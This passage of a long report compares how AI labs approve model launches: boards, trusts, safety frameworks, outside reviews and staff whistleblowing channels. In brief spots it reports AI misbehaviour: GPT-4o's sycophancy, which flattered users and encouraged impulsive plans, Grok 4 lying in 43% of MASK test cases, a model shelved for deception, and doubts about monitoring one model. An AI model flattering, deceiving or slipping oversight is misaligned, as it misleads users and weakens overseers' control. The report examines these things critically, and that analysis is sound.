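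The rewrite also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that Anthropic grades itself on. One goal was to build an internal method for finding ways around its weapons classifiers. The method had to be at least as good as the combined efforts of participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) marks the goal as completed on October 6, almost three months early. Such goals can be useful, but Anthropic can miss one and still launch.

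### What the trust can do about a launch

Anthropic explained that being a public benefit corporation does not make its directors accountable to the public. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust was meant to supply that accountability through the power to choose directors. The trust would choose one of five directors at first and a majority over time, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

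The trustees' power over board seats works slowly. If they object to a launch, they can't order the company to stop. They can ask the directors they elected to act, and replace them if they refuse. But directors have to use their own judgment, so even the new ones might not overrule the chief executive. By the time a new majority had met, the model might have been public for weeks. The power is better suited to replacing a chief executive who repeatedly takes bad risks.

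The directors elected by the trust can lose their majority on the board when a seat is vacant. In October 2026, before the company went public, one of the trust's four seats was vacant, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post by loops (2026) on the forum LessWrong. That left three directors elected by the trust and three others, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. The chief executive broke ties, so if the trust's three directors had voted to stop a launch and the other three had voted to go ahead, Amodei would have decided the matter.

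The trust's position also depends on the shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the stock market filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Trustees who used their power too aggressively might therefore lose it, but the founders would need the employees' support, and employees who joined for the company's safety mission might refuse to give it.

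The trust has gained some smaller powers that bear more directly on launches. Since April 2026, it has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs its approval for the reviewers. Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not asked for a review when the August report came out. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway.

### Staff reports and admitted breaches

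Employees who think Anthropic has broken its policy can report it anonymously. They can choose among several recipients, including the RSO and at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, a board member must be among the recipients. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly and to protect the person from retaliation. An update published in March 2026 added more reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might be a violation.

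The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If a report proves correct and involves a material safety risk, the company must notify the board promptly, but it does not have to tell the public. An employee who learned a few days before a launch that it broke the rules could start an investigation, but the policy would not automatically hold the launch until the investigation finished.

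Staff see much of the evidence. At least 200 employees receive the full Risk Report, and staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were supposed to get the full report. Anthropic said it needed to restrict the most sensitive information as the company grew.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted four shortfalls from the first year of its policy:

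- It had finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It had changed its tests of autonomy without updating the policy, which one reading of the rules required.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the required safety margin, which was meant to cover a sixfold increase in scale.

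The third shortfall is the most serious for a release decision, since those tests may have understated what the models could do. Anthropic judged that all four shortfalls had posed minimal risk. It responded partly by extending the testing interval from three months to six and dropping the sixfold margin, which it said nobody could yet measure with confidence. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also made the policy easier to comply with.

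Anthropic now promises to commission an outside check, about once a year, of whether it followed its procedures. The check does not assess whether the company's decisions were good.

### What outside reviewers found

METR has been the main outside reviewer of Anthropic's reports. In the February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and published both its original review and an updated one.

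METR reviewed two parts of the August report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to block publication or remove any material, but made no redactions.

METR had much more access for the second part. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

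The disagreement was partly about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding it up, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and it called a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

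Anthropic's definition of the threshold was also changing. On July 8, a week before the date of the models METR assessed, the company clarified that the threshold did not cover cases where AI sped up research but other factors slowed it down, leaving overall progress level. It said the concept had proven hard to define precisely. To judge whether a model crossed the threshold, an outsider therefore has to check both the evidence and the definition in force at the time.

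METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it to avoid helping other developers. METR was free to publish its broad conclusions and to disclose that there were redactions, so the public has a credible second opinion but can't repeat the analysis behind it.

The reviews also came too late to affect the decisions they covered. METR published its two reviews of the August report 67 and 83 days after it came out. An outside review is compulsory only when the trust requests one, or when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions. Even then, the reviewers get the report up to a week after the board and the trust do, and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company, with access similar to that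 of its own risk teams. These evaluators could raise problems before a launch, but Anthropic has not said they could stop one.

### Compared with OpenAI

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who advises | The Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write and criticize the Risk Report, and sometimes outsiders |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the RSO; the board and the trust must also approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on comparisons with rivals |
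| Who is told | The board's safety committee, before major releases | The board and the trust, after the executives approve a Risk Report |
| Who can reverse the decision | The board; its safety committee can also halt a release | The board, through its general authority over management; the trust only by changing the directors |

Anthropic has the stronger check within management, because an executive who wants to launch a model needs a colleague to sign off too. Above management, OpenAI's check is stronger. Its safety committee, made up mostly of outsiders, can hold back a particular model before launch and has testified that it has done so.

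The companies also differ in who can change the rules. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on changes to its framework. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The board therefore presumably approved the February 2026 rewrite, which removed the general promise to pause.

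## Google, Meta and xAI: councils, product sign-off and executive decisions

OpenAI and Anthropic name the officers who can approve a launch. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) gives that job to an unspecified "appropriate governance function". Meta refers only to its leadership, and xAI's public rules barely address who approves a launch. For all three companies, much of what outsiders know about who decides comes from reporters and former employees.

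### How Google accepts a risk

Google's main thresholds are Critical Capability Levels, abilities that could lead to severe harm without safeguards. Version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, added a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Staff test how close a new frontier model is to these levels before its first external release. They repeat the full assessment for a later version only if it is meaningfully more capable and the change could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk.

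A model that reaches none of the levels counts as acceptable. If it reaches one, staff add safeguards and assess the remaining risk, and at a critical level they must also write a safety case. Google can then release the model only if the governance function decides that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google also needs this approval for high-risk internal uses, such as having a model build the company's security systems, when the risk comes from automated AI research or from models that might undermine human control.

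On paper this is a veto, but it is hard to tell who holds it. Version 2.0, from February 2025, named three councils as examples of bodies that would approve Google's response when a model came near a threshold: the AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Trust & Safety Compliance Council. Version 3.1 has a new one-paragraph section on governance, which mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews with escalation procedures" but does not name any person or council.

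A member of the research group GovAI objected, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that this doesn't specify who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The objection is fair, because an escalation procedure sends a dispute to someone more senior, and a safety reviewer's influence depends a good deal on who that is.

The standard for an acceptable risk is also loose. When Google judges the risk of misuse, it can consider that rivals already offer similar models with weaker safeguards. OpenAI has a comparable clause but, unlike Google, must tell the public when it lowers its requirements. Google can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies use for similar models.

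The framework is stricter about small trials. Google can give a model to a few trusted testers without the full assessment only if the governance function accepts the risk. Under that rule, a Google product team would have needed approval before running a test like Microsoft's in India.

### Councils that advise and a forum that approves

In April 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) described the work of two of those councils. The AGI Safety Council, led by co-founder Shane Legg, analyzed the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) and made recommendations. The Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim, checked projects against Google's AI principles. By December, its tasks included monitoring new risks, reviewing safety assessments and putting safeguards in place (Google DeepMind, 2025).

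These are mostly an adviser's tasks, although a council that reviews safety assessments may also be able to reject them.

Google's *Progress Report* (2026), published in February, contains the most direct statement about who approves a model. It says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases". This forum may be the unnamed governance function, but the framework Google published two months later doesn't mention the forum. It is also unclear who sits on the forum and whether Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule it.

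A third council, the AGI Futures Council, includes Alphabet directors and senior Google managers. It advises the board and management on long-term opportunities and risks. Unlike OpenAI's safety committee, it has no stated role in individual launches.

Google reviews launches in products such as Search, Chrome and the Gemini app separately from the model itself. It does this through central expert reviews and forums for particular kinds of application.

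Chrome's AI agent shows why a second review makes sense. It can carry out tasks on websites, so Google requires it to get a person's confirmation before it buys something, posts on social media or uses a password. A review of the underlying model alone would not cover these actions, because they depend on the product built around it.

More reviews also mean more people who can delay a launch, though their power may be narrow. Blocking a Chrome feature, for example, doesn't withdraw the model, which developers may already be using.

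### The objection to Bard

The best-known dispute about Google's reviews predates all these arrangements. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's managers wanted to respond quickly. In January 2023, *The New York Times* reported that Google had created a "Green Lane" to speed up approval by the staff who checked whether its AI was fair and ethical. According to a presentation the newspaper had seen, Google also planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would take.

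A second *Times* article, by Nico Grant and Karen Weise in April 2023, described how this affected Bard, Google's first public rival to ChatGPT. In March, two reviewers in the Responsible Innovation group recommended blocking the launch because they thought the chatbot wasn't ready. Two people familiar with the process told the newspaper that the group's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to users in the United States and Britain on March 21.

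Gennai told the *Times* that Bard was an experiment, so the reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to go ahead. She said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added more risks to the document. Google said such internal debates were why it had released Bard only as a limited experiment.

The two accounts conflict over whether the edited document was milder, but Gennai did not deny changing it. If the rules were as she described in her defense, whoever labeled a product an experiment also took away the reviewers' right to recommend against it, even though the public was about to use it.

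The reviewers advised a manager, who advised the people in charge. An executive who read only the final document might never have learned that two specialists wanted to stop the launch. Gennai may have had good reasons to disagree with them, but she could have added her view and left theirs in. Anthropic's current policy is better on this point, at least on paper, because the decision-makers receive the internal criticism along with the report.

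The same article suggests that senior reviewers were under pressure too. Soon after ChatGPT's release, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, met members of the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of research and safety executives. In a recording reviewed by the *Times*, Gennai told her staff that Walker had called releasing AI products a company priority and asked the executives to get in line. She said some of them had replied that they would keep their safety standards. Council members may have kept their formal powers, but after that meeting they knew that a refusal would conflict with the chief executive's plans.

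### Moving the reviewers in and out of the lab

In 2024, Google moved the responsible AI teams in its research division to Google DeepMind "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its *Building for our AI future*. It later planned to move a responsibility team of about 90 people out of Google DeepMind and into global affairs in early September 2026, according to DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026).

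Some staff worried that the move would make the team less independent and less able to spot dangers in new models. They also feared losing access, according to Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*. Global affairs handles lobbying and public policy, and Walker was leading it when he spoke to the council in 2022.

Both locations have advantages. Reviewers inside the lab can see a model early and talk to the people training it, but they share a boss with those people. Reviewers outside the lab can criticize it more freely, if it still shows them the model. But lobbyists may prefer not to have a written record of serious risks, which makes them an awkward influence on the reviewers who write it. The reports cover the team's position in the company but don't establish whether it could block a launch before or after the move.

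Demis Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind in August 2026, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Chief technology officer Koray Kavukcuoglu took over operations as a senior vice president. Fortune (2026) reported that he answers directly to Pichai and that the lab no longer has its own chief executive in charge. A launch dispute he could not settle would presumably go to Pichai, but Google's published rules don't confirm this.

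### A model card 22 days late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, and within days offered it to free users of the Gemini app. Google published the model card 22 days after the launch, on April 16. It told the news site TechCrunch that it had tested the model for safety but considered the release experimental, and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available.

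The first card was only a few pages long, and critics complained that it left out the results of tests under the Frontier Safety Framework. Google had added more detail by June. In August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking an international promise to be open about its testing. Google said it was keeping its commitments.

Outsiders could not tell from the late card whether Google had finished the tests in March and spent three weeks writing, or whether reviewers were still waiting for results while people used the model. As with Bard, calling the product "experimental" let Google postpone a normal step for something the public could already use.

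Google now publishes much more. Google DeepMind presents the full test results and safeguards for its frontier models in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It covers the thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, how well the safeguards resist jailbreaks, testing by outsiders, and the risk of losing control of the model. Google also reports that Argon does not significantly speed up AI research from end to end.

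The timing of Argon's release was also easier to defend. On September 30, 2026, Google gave the model only to vetted cybersecurity experts and gave the US government early access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. The safety report is dated October, and *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced Google's approach to the public on October 13. The first testers therefore seem to have had the model before the public had the evidence, which is a smaller problem with a selected group than with a free app.

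But Google's Frontier Safety Framework still sets no deadline for publishing results. Its disclosure section commits Google only to "aim to share" information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety.

### Meta's three stages

Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 divides the company's decision process into three stages, "plan", "evaluate and mitigate", and "decide". Staff first work out which catastrophes a planned model might make possible, such as a biological attack. They then test the model, add safeguards and estimate the remaining risk. Research and product teams review that estimate, with specialists from other fields if needed.

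In the last stage, Meta's leadership can ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the model. If the remaining risk is "critical" and Meta cannot reduce it, the company stops development. If the risk is "high", Meta does not release the model until safeguards bring the risk down to "moderate".

Meta reserves the critical rating for a model that would "uniquely" enable one of its catastrophe scenarios. A model that would help with an attack might therefore not receive that rating if attackers could already get the same help elsewhere. Like Google, Meta can treat competitors' releases as a reason to think its own model adds less risk.

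The 2025 framework leaves the final decision to senior leaders but does not name them, so it does not specify whether Mark Zuckerberg has to approve a frontier model himself. He has voting control of Meta, so nobody there could hold back a launch for long against his wishes.

In April 2026, Meta replaced this document with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls "significantly updated and more rigorous". The new version builds on the old one but may have changed some of the three stages.

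Meta announced the new framework on April 8, the day it unveiled Muse Spark, the first model from its rebuilt AI team. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta said it had evaluated Muse Spark extensively under the updated rules before deployment. The rules may well be stricter, but because Meta published them after the evaluation, outsiders could not check whether it had settled them before seeing the results. The next model will be a better test, because Meta would have to change a public document to release a model that failed the rules.

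Other decisions fall outside the framework. In July, Meta released the first image model from the team behind Muse Spark and let people use AI to edit photos that others had posted on public Instagram accounts, according to Fortune (2026). That fell to Meta's product and privacy reviews. The privacy review exists partly because a US regulator demanded it.

### Who approved Meta's chatbot rules

The most detailed evidence about sign-off at Meta concerns its instructions for how its chatbots should behave. In August 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, an internal document of more than 200 pages that set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the chatbots. It allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children.

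According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved these standards, as had its chief ethicist. This approval doesn't fit the usual explanation for a bad product decision, that a product team went around the reviewers. Several departments can each approve a long document while assuming that another has read the worst page. The public does not know whether anyone objected to that passage.

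Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the examples were erroneous and conflicted with the company's policies, which prohibit content that sexualizes children. He also acknowledged that Meta had enforced its policies inconsistently.

Stone's reply does not explain how erroneous examples got through four kinds of approval. If they contradicted Meta's policies, the departments either missed the contradiction or didn't think it was one. Meta removed the passages only after a reporter asked about them, which suggests that no internal check was about to catch them.

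Reuters also reported, citing unnamed employees, that Zuckerberg had told product managers they were too cautious about releasing AI companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. If the account is accurate, the departments knew what the chief executive wanted when they reviewed the rules. The account does not show that he knew about or approved the passages on children.

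### What xAI has written down

xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, which it published in August 2025, includes two numerical conditions for deployment. A model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests that xAI considers forbidden, such as requests for help with biological weapons. It must also lie in fewer than half of the cases in MASK, a test that checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. These conditions may be why *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted xAI among the companies with rules for halting a deployment.

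Numerical limits are useful because outsiders can check them, but the second one is very lenient. Grok 4 passed even though xAI reported that it lied in 43% of the MASK cases.

The framework is much vaguer about people's roles. xAI wrote that it intended to give each major risk, such as weapons or loss of control, an "owner" responsible for reducing it. It did not give these owners a veto or say who would decide if one of them objected to a launch. The framework also allowed employees to report concerns and listed steps xAI might take in an emergency, including temporarily shutting down a model. The chief executive, Elon Musk, presumably has the last word, though this is inferred from his control of the company, not from a published rule.

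xAI has also released major models without saying how it tested them. Grok 3 came out in February 2025 with no system card. Grok 4 followed on July 9, and its card appeared on August 20, six weeks later. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly called the Grok 4 launch irresponsible or reckless. Dan Hendrycks, an outside safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but nobody outside could see the results at the time. Grok 4.1 had a card when it launched that November.

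xAI released Grok 4 one day after an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. xAI apologized and blamed a change to the code around the chatbot, which it said had been live for 16 hours and was separate from the underlying model. If so, a review of the new model might not have found the fault, but a company with a strong safety reviewer might still have delayed the launch a few days to make sure.

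Another xAI post-mortem gives firmer evidence about authority, because in it the company admitted that one person could change a product used by millions without anyone else's agreement. In May 2025, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorization, bypassing the company's review of such changes. It promised that employees would no longer be able to change the instructions without review.

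### Safety staff at xAI before the image scandal

In late December 2025 and early January 2026, people used Grok on X to make sexualized images from photographs of real women and, in some cases, children. Reporters then asked what xAI's safety staff had been able to do beforehand.

CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about restrictions on Grok and had objected to limits on its image generator at a meeting in the weeks before the scandal. Around the same time, three people who worked on safety or the model's behavior, including the head of product safety, announced that they were leaving. They did not publicly connect their departures to the dispute. *The Washington Post* found that the company's AI safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025.

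In February, a former employee told *The Verge* that safety was "a dead org" at xAI. Another said Musk wanted the model to be more unhinged because he saw safety as a form of censorship.

These accounts agree, and xAI could easily have corrected the reported size of the team. But most of the sources were anonymous, and former employees may have the strongest complaints. None of the reports describes Musk overruling a safety reviewer's formal recommendation against the image-editing feature. It is possible that nobody asked for one.

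xAI answered many press questions with an automatic message accusing traditional media of lying. Musk said that he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, that the model was supposed to refuse illegal requests, and that the company fixed any failure at once. X later blocked Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. On the wider criticism, Musk has argued that safety is every employee's job and that a separate department would mainly serve to calm outsiders.

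This view has some merit, because a safety department without power can give false comfort. Google's review of Bard may be an example. But even if everyone at a company shares responsibility for safety, its engineers still need to know who can stop a launch. At xAI, Musk is the only person publicly identified as having that power. There is no sworn evidence about xAI's decisions comparable to that about OpenAI, and no outside reviewer has published an account of how xAI makes them.

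### A large product company and a founder's lab

At Google, a warning may have to pass through a lab, a policy organization and a product team before it reaches someone who can act on it. Each manager can shorten or soften it, and afterward it can be hard to tell who made the decision. The same structure gives less senior employees some power, because a lawyer or a security engineer can delay a feature in Chrome without confronting Pichai.

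At xAI, a staff member's warning passes through fewer people before it reaches the founder, who can withdraw a feature the same afternoon if he agrees. If he disagrees, the staff member has no one else to appeal to. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported.

Meta has features of both Google and xAI. Its lawyers, policy staff and engineers all approved the chatbot rules, as they might at Google, and its founder can overrule them all. More signatures would not have helped unless someone had read the passage on children and been willing to refuse approval. At Google, the most useful change would be to name the members of the Launch Review forum and send them the reviewers' original recommendations. At Meta and xAI, a reviewer would also need protection from the founder, which neither company's directors can promise.

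## How warnings from testers and staff are weighed

Testers' warnings can be vaguer than those of the two Google reviewers who opposed Bard, who could explain their reasons in a document. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's testers had little more than a feeling that an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because the measurements looked good. It withdrew the update within days because ChatGPT had started flattering users, confirming their doubts, and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans.

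### What the tests of GPT-4o missed

Before releasing a ChatGPT update, OpenAI ran automated tests on fixed sets of questions covering mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results of these offline evaluations "generally looked good", according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and habits with those of people using the old one. The users seemed to like the new version.

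Safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly checked whether the model would help someone with bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. It had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, although some of its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot.

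A change in training made the A/B test less useful. OpenAI had begun rewarding the model partly for thumbs-up ratings from users, and it believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The A/B test also relied partly on this kind of rating, so a model that had learned to win approval by agreeing with people was likely to do well in it.

In the remaining check, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check", experienced staff talked to the model. By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy at this stage. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

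Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported a clearer warning in *The New York Times* in November 2025. According to their account of the launch, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep conversations going and to validate users with over-the-top language. Employees also told the reporters that people who tried this version were more likely to return to it daily, which is good for business.

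The two accounts conflict on whether anyone flagged sycophancy before launch. OpenAI acknowledges in its post that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which makes the newspaper's version easier to believe. If the newspaper is right, whoever approved the launch had been told about the problem and still gave more weight to the user data.

OpenAI has not said who made the launch decision. It wrote in its post that "we decided to launch the model" because of the positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call". The Safety Advisory Group probably had no part in the decision, since the Preparedness Framework covers dangerous abilities and flattery isn't one of them.

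The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for up to five days.

### How an average can hide a serious fault

In a hypothetical trial, 10,000 people use the old version of a chatbot and another 10,000 use the new one. The old version gets a positive rating from 80% of its users and the new one from 84%. Each group includes 100 people in a mental health crisis. The old version makes the crisis worse for one of them, while the new version, which agrees with whatever they believe, makes it worse for ten.

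The nine extra people are 0.09% of their group. Even if all nine switched from a thumbs-up to a thumbs-down, the approval rate would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point, and chance commonly shifts the gap between groups of this size by half a point. The nine might not complain at all, because the chatbot is telling them they are right. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the same rate would mean 450,000 more people harmed.

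A larger trial would not help much if it still measured average approval. A tester who played someone in crisis would be more likely to catch a fault that appears in such conversations. If the fault appeared in 1 of 10 of them, the tester would have about an 88% chance of seeing it at least once in 20 conversations (1 − 0.9²⁰). But the tester would then have only a couple of alarming transcripts to weigh against a chart based on thousands of users.

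Testers can still be wrong. OpenAI has not published how often testers said a model felt off before launches that went well. If they said so about most updates, a manager who obeyed every warning would hardly ever release anything. Recording each warning and checking it against what users later reported would help the company learn whose instincts to trust.

### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is only rough measurements or testers' impressions and an A/B test looks good. It also added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned an optional early trial for some updates, and said it would announce even subtle changes. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected users to notice little difference.

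Testers no longer have to quantify a bad feeling about a model before it can count against a launch, which shifts some of the burden of proof away from them. NASA managers demanded similar quantification from engineers at the contractor Thiokol on the eve of the *Challenger* launch in 1986.

OpenAI said it would explicitly approve a model's behavior before each launch, but did not say who would give the approval or whether the testers could withhold it. A manager could read the testers' comments, weigh them and launch anyway without breaking the new rule. Behavior can evidently stop a release now, since OpenAI cited deception when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. But that decision may have rested on test scores rather than anyone's impressions.

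### Where staff can take an objection

An employee who loses the argument in a launch meeting can still raise the objection through several other routes. At OpenAI, the routes differ mainly in whether the objection reaches someone with power over the launch.

| Route at OpenAI | Who receives the objection | Whether it can delay a launch |
|---|---|---|
| Launch and research meetings | Colleagues and managers | Only if the person in charge agrees |
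| Compliance, or the anonymous Integrity Line | The Compliance team, which may pass it to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) | Not by itself |
| Request for the SAG's findings | Nobody; the employee receives a summary | No |
| Direct letter to the SSC | The committee's members | Yes, if the committee chooses to act |
| Report to a government agency | For example, California's attorney general | Not by itself; whistleblower law mainly protects the person reporting |

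OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from "AI safety concerns". For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, compliance staff consult experts and check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, a process the policy describes as not a formal investigation.

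That check might have achieved nothing in the GPT-4o launch. The people in charge knew about the testers' doubts and had the trial results, so Compliance could reasonably have found that the proper people had made an informed decision and closed the matter. The process is better suited to cases where someone has hidden a test result from the decision-makers. It also has no stated deadline for safety concerns, while the GPT-4o rollout took two days.

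In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to "track and appropriately investigate" breaches of the framework. The newer policy lists noncompliance with the framework as a safety concern, which gets no formal investigation, but counts intentional violations of safety policies as misconduct. An employee who suspects that a launch is breaking the rules may therefore have to allege intent to get a formal investigation.

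The right to request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation could provide some of the evidence. But the framework sets no deadline for answering requests, so the summary might arrive after the launch.

Staff have been able to report concerns anonymously at any hour since April 2024, when OpenAI opened the Integrity Line. Anonymity may not help much in a small testing team, where the details of a complaint can reveal who made it. The policy also doesn't list the SSC among the places where staff can raise a concern directly. Compliance decides whether to pass concerns on to the committee, so the committee may never see a complaint that Compliance considers settled.

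Even so, OpenAI has published more about whistleblowing than most of its rivals. AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, reviewed the company's 2024 policy and called it the most comprehensive public commitment from a frontier lab. At the time, Anthropic had published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, while xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policies.

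Going straight to directors can be risky. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, said that OpenAI's human resources staff gave him a warning for sending the board a memo about security. Mowshowitz discusses this account in *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking information, Woo and Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. The company has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

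*The Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. According to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which relayed the story, the company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false". The order of events does not prove that she was dismissed for her objection, but the dismissal may still discourage colleagues from raising their own.

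### The dismissals of October 2026

The case that drew the most attention concerned Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three safety researchers who later wrote to the SSC. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) recounts an October 1 report in *The Wall Street Journal* that OpenAI had dismissed them for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

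OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. The company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not give details. It did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face investigation.

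The researchers' accounts differ from OpenAI's and, in their particulars, from one another. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, set out what each of them said:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He answered that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and its IT staff did not finish removing it when she asked them to.
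- Balesni believed OpenAI had dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. Their joint letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

They also denied leaking to *The Information*, which published an article on September 1 about whether OpenAI could still monitor Astra. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing the messages and documents. Both sides could be partly right, since someone can break an information rule while doing useful safety work.

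OpenAI's policy forbids retaliation against people who raise concerns in good faith, but lists unauthorized disclosure to third parties as misconduct. The Compliance team that receives safety concerns is also one of the teams that may investigate leaks. An employee who gives an outside auditor more documents than authorized could therefore be investigated for misconduct rather than protected for raising a concern, and company staff would decide which treatment applies.

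In a letter of September 9, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI had set the terms of the Hugging Face audit and limited the auditor to data from one week of the agents' activity. With so little data, an auditor depends more on employees who can explain what it leaves out. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving auditors less access. No public evidence connects the dismissals to an objection about a particular launch.

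### Assessors inside OpenAI

On September 12, 2026, Sam Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems, after Anthropic had announced a similar plan. Outside testers had usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that such tests could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face breach, because that problem arose much earlier in development.

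OpenAI named four organizations on November 16, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks and access differ:

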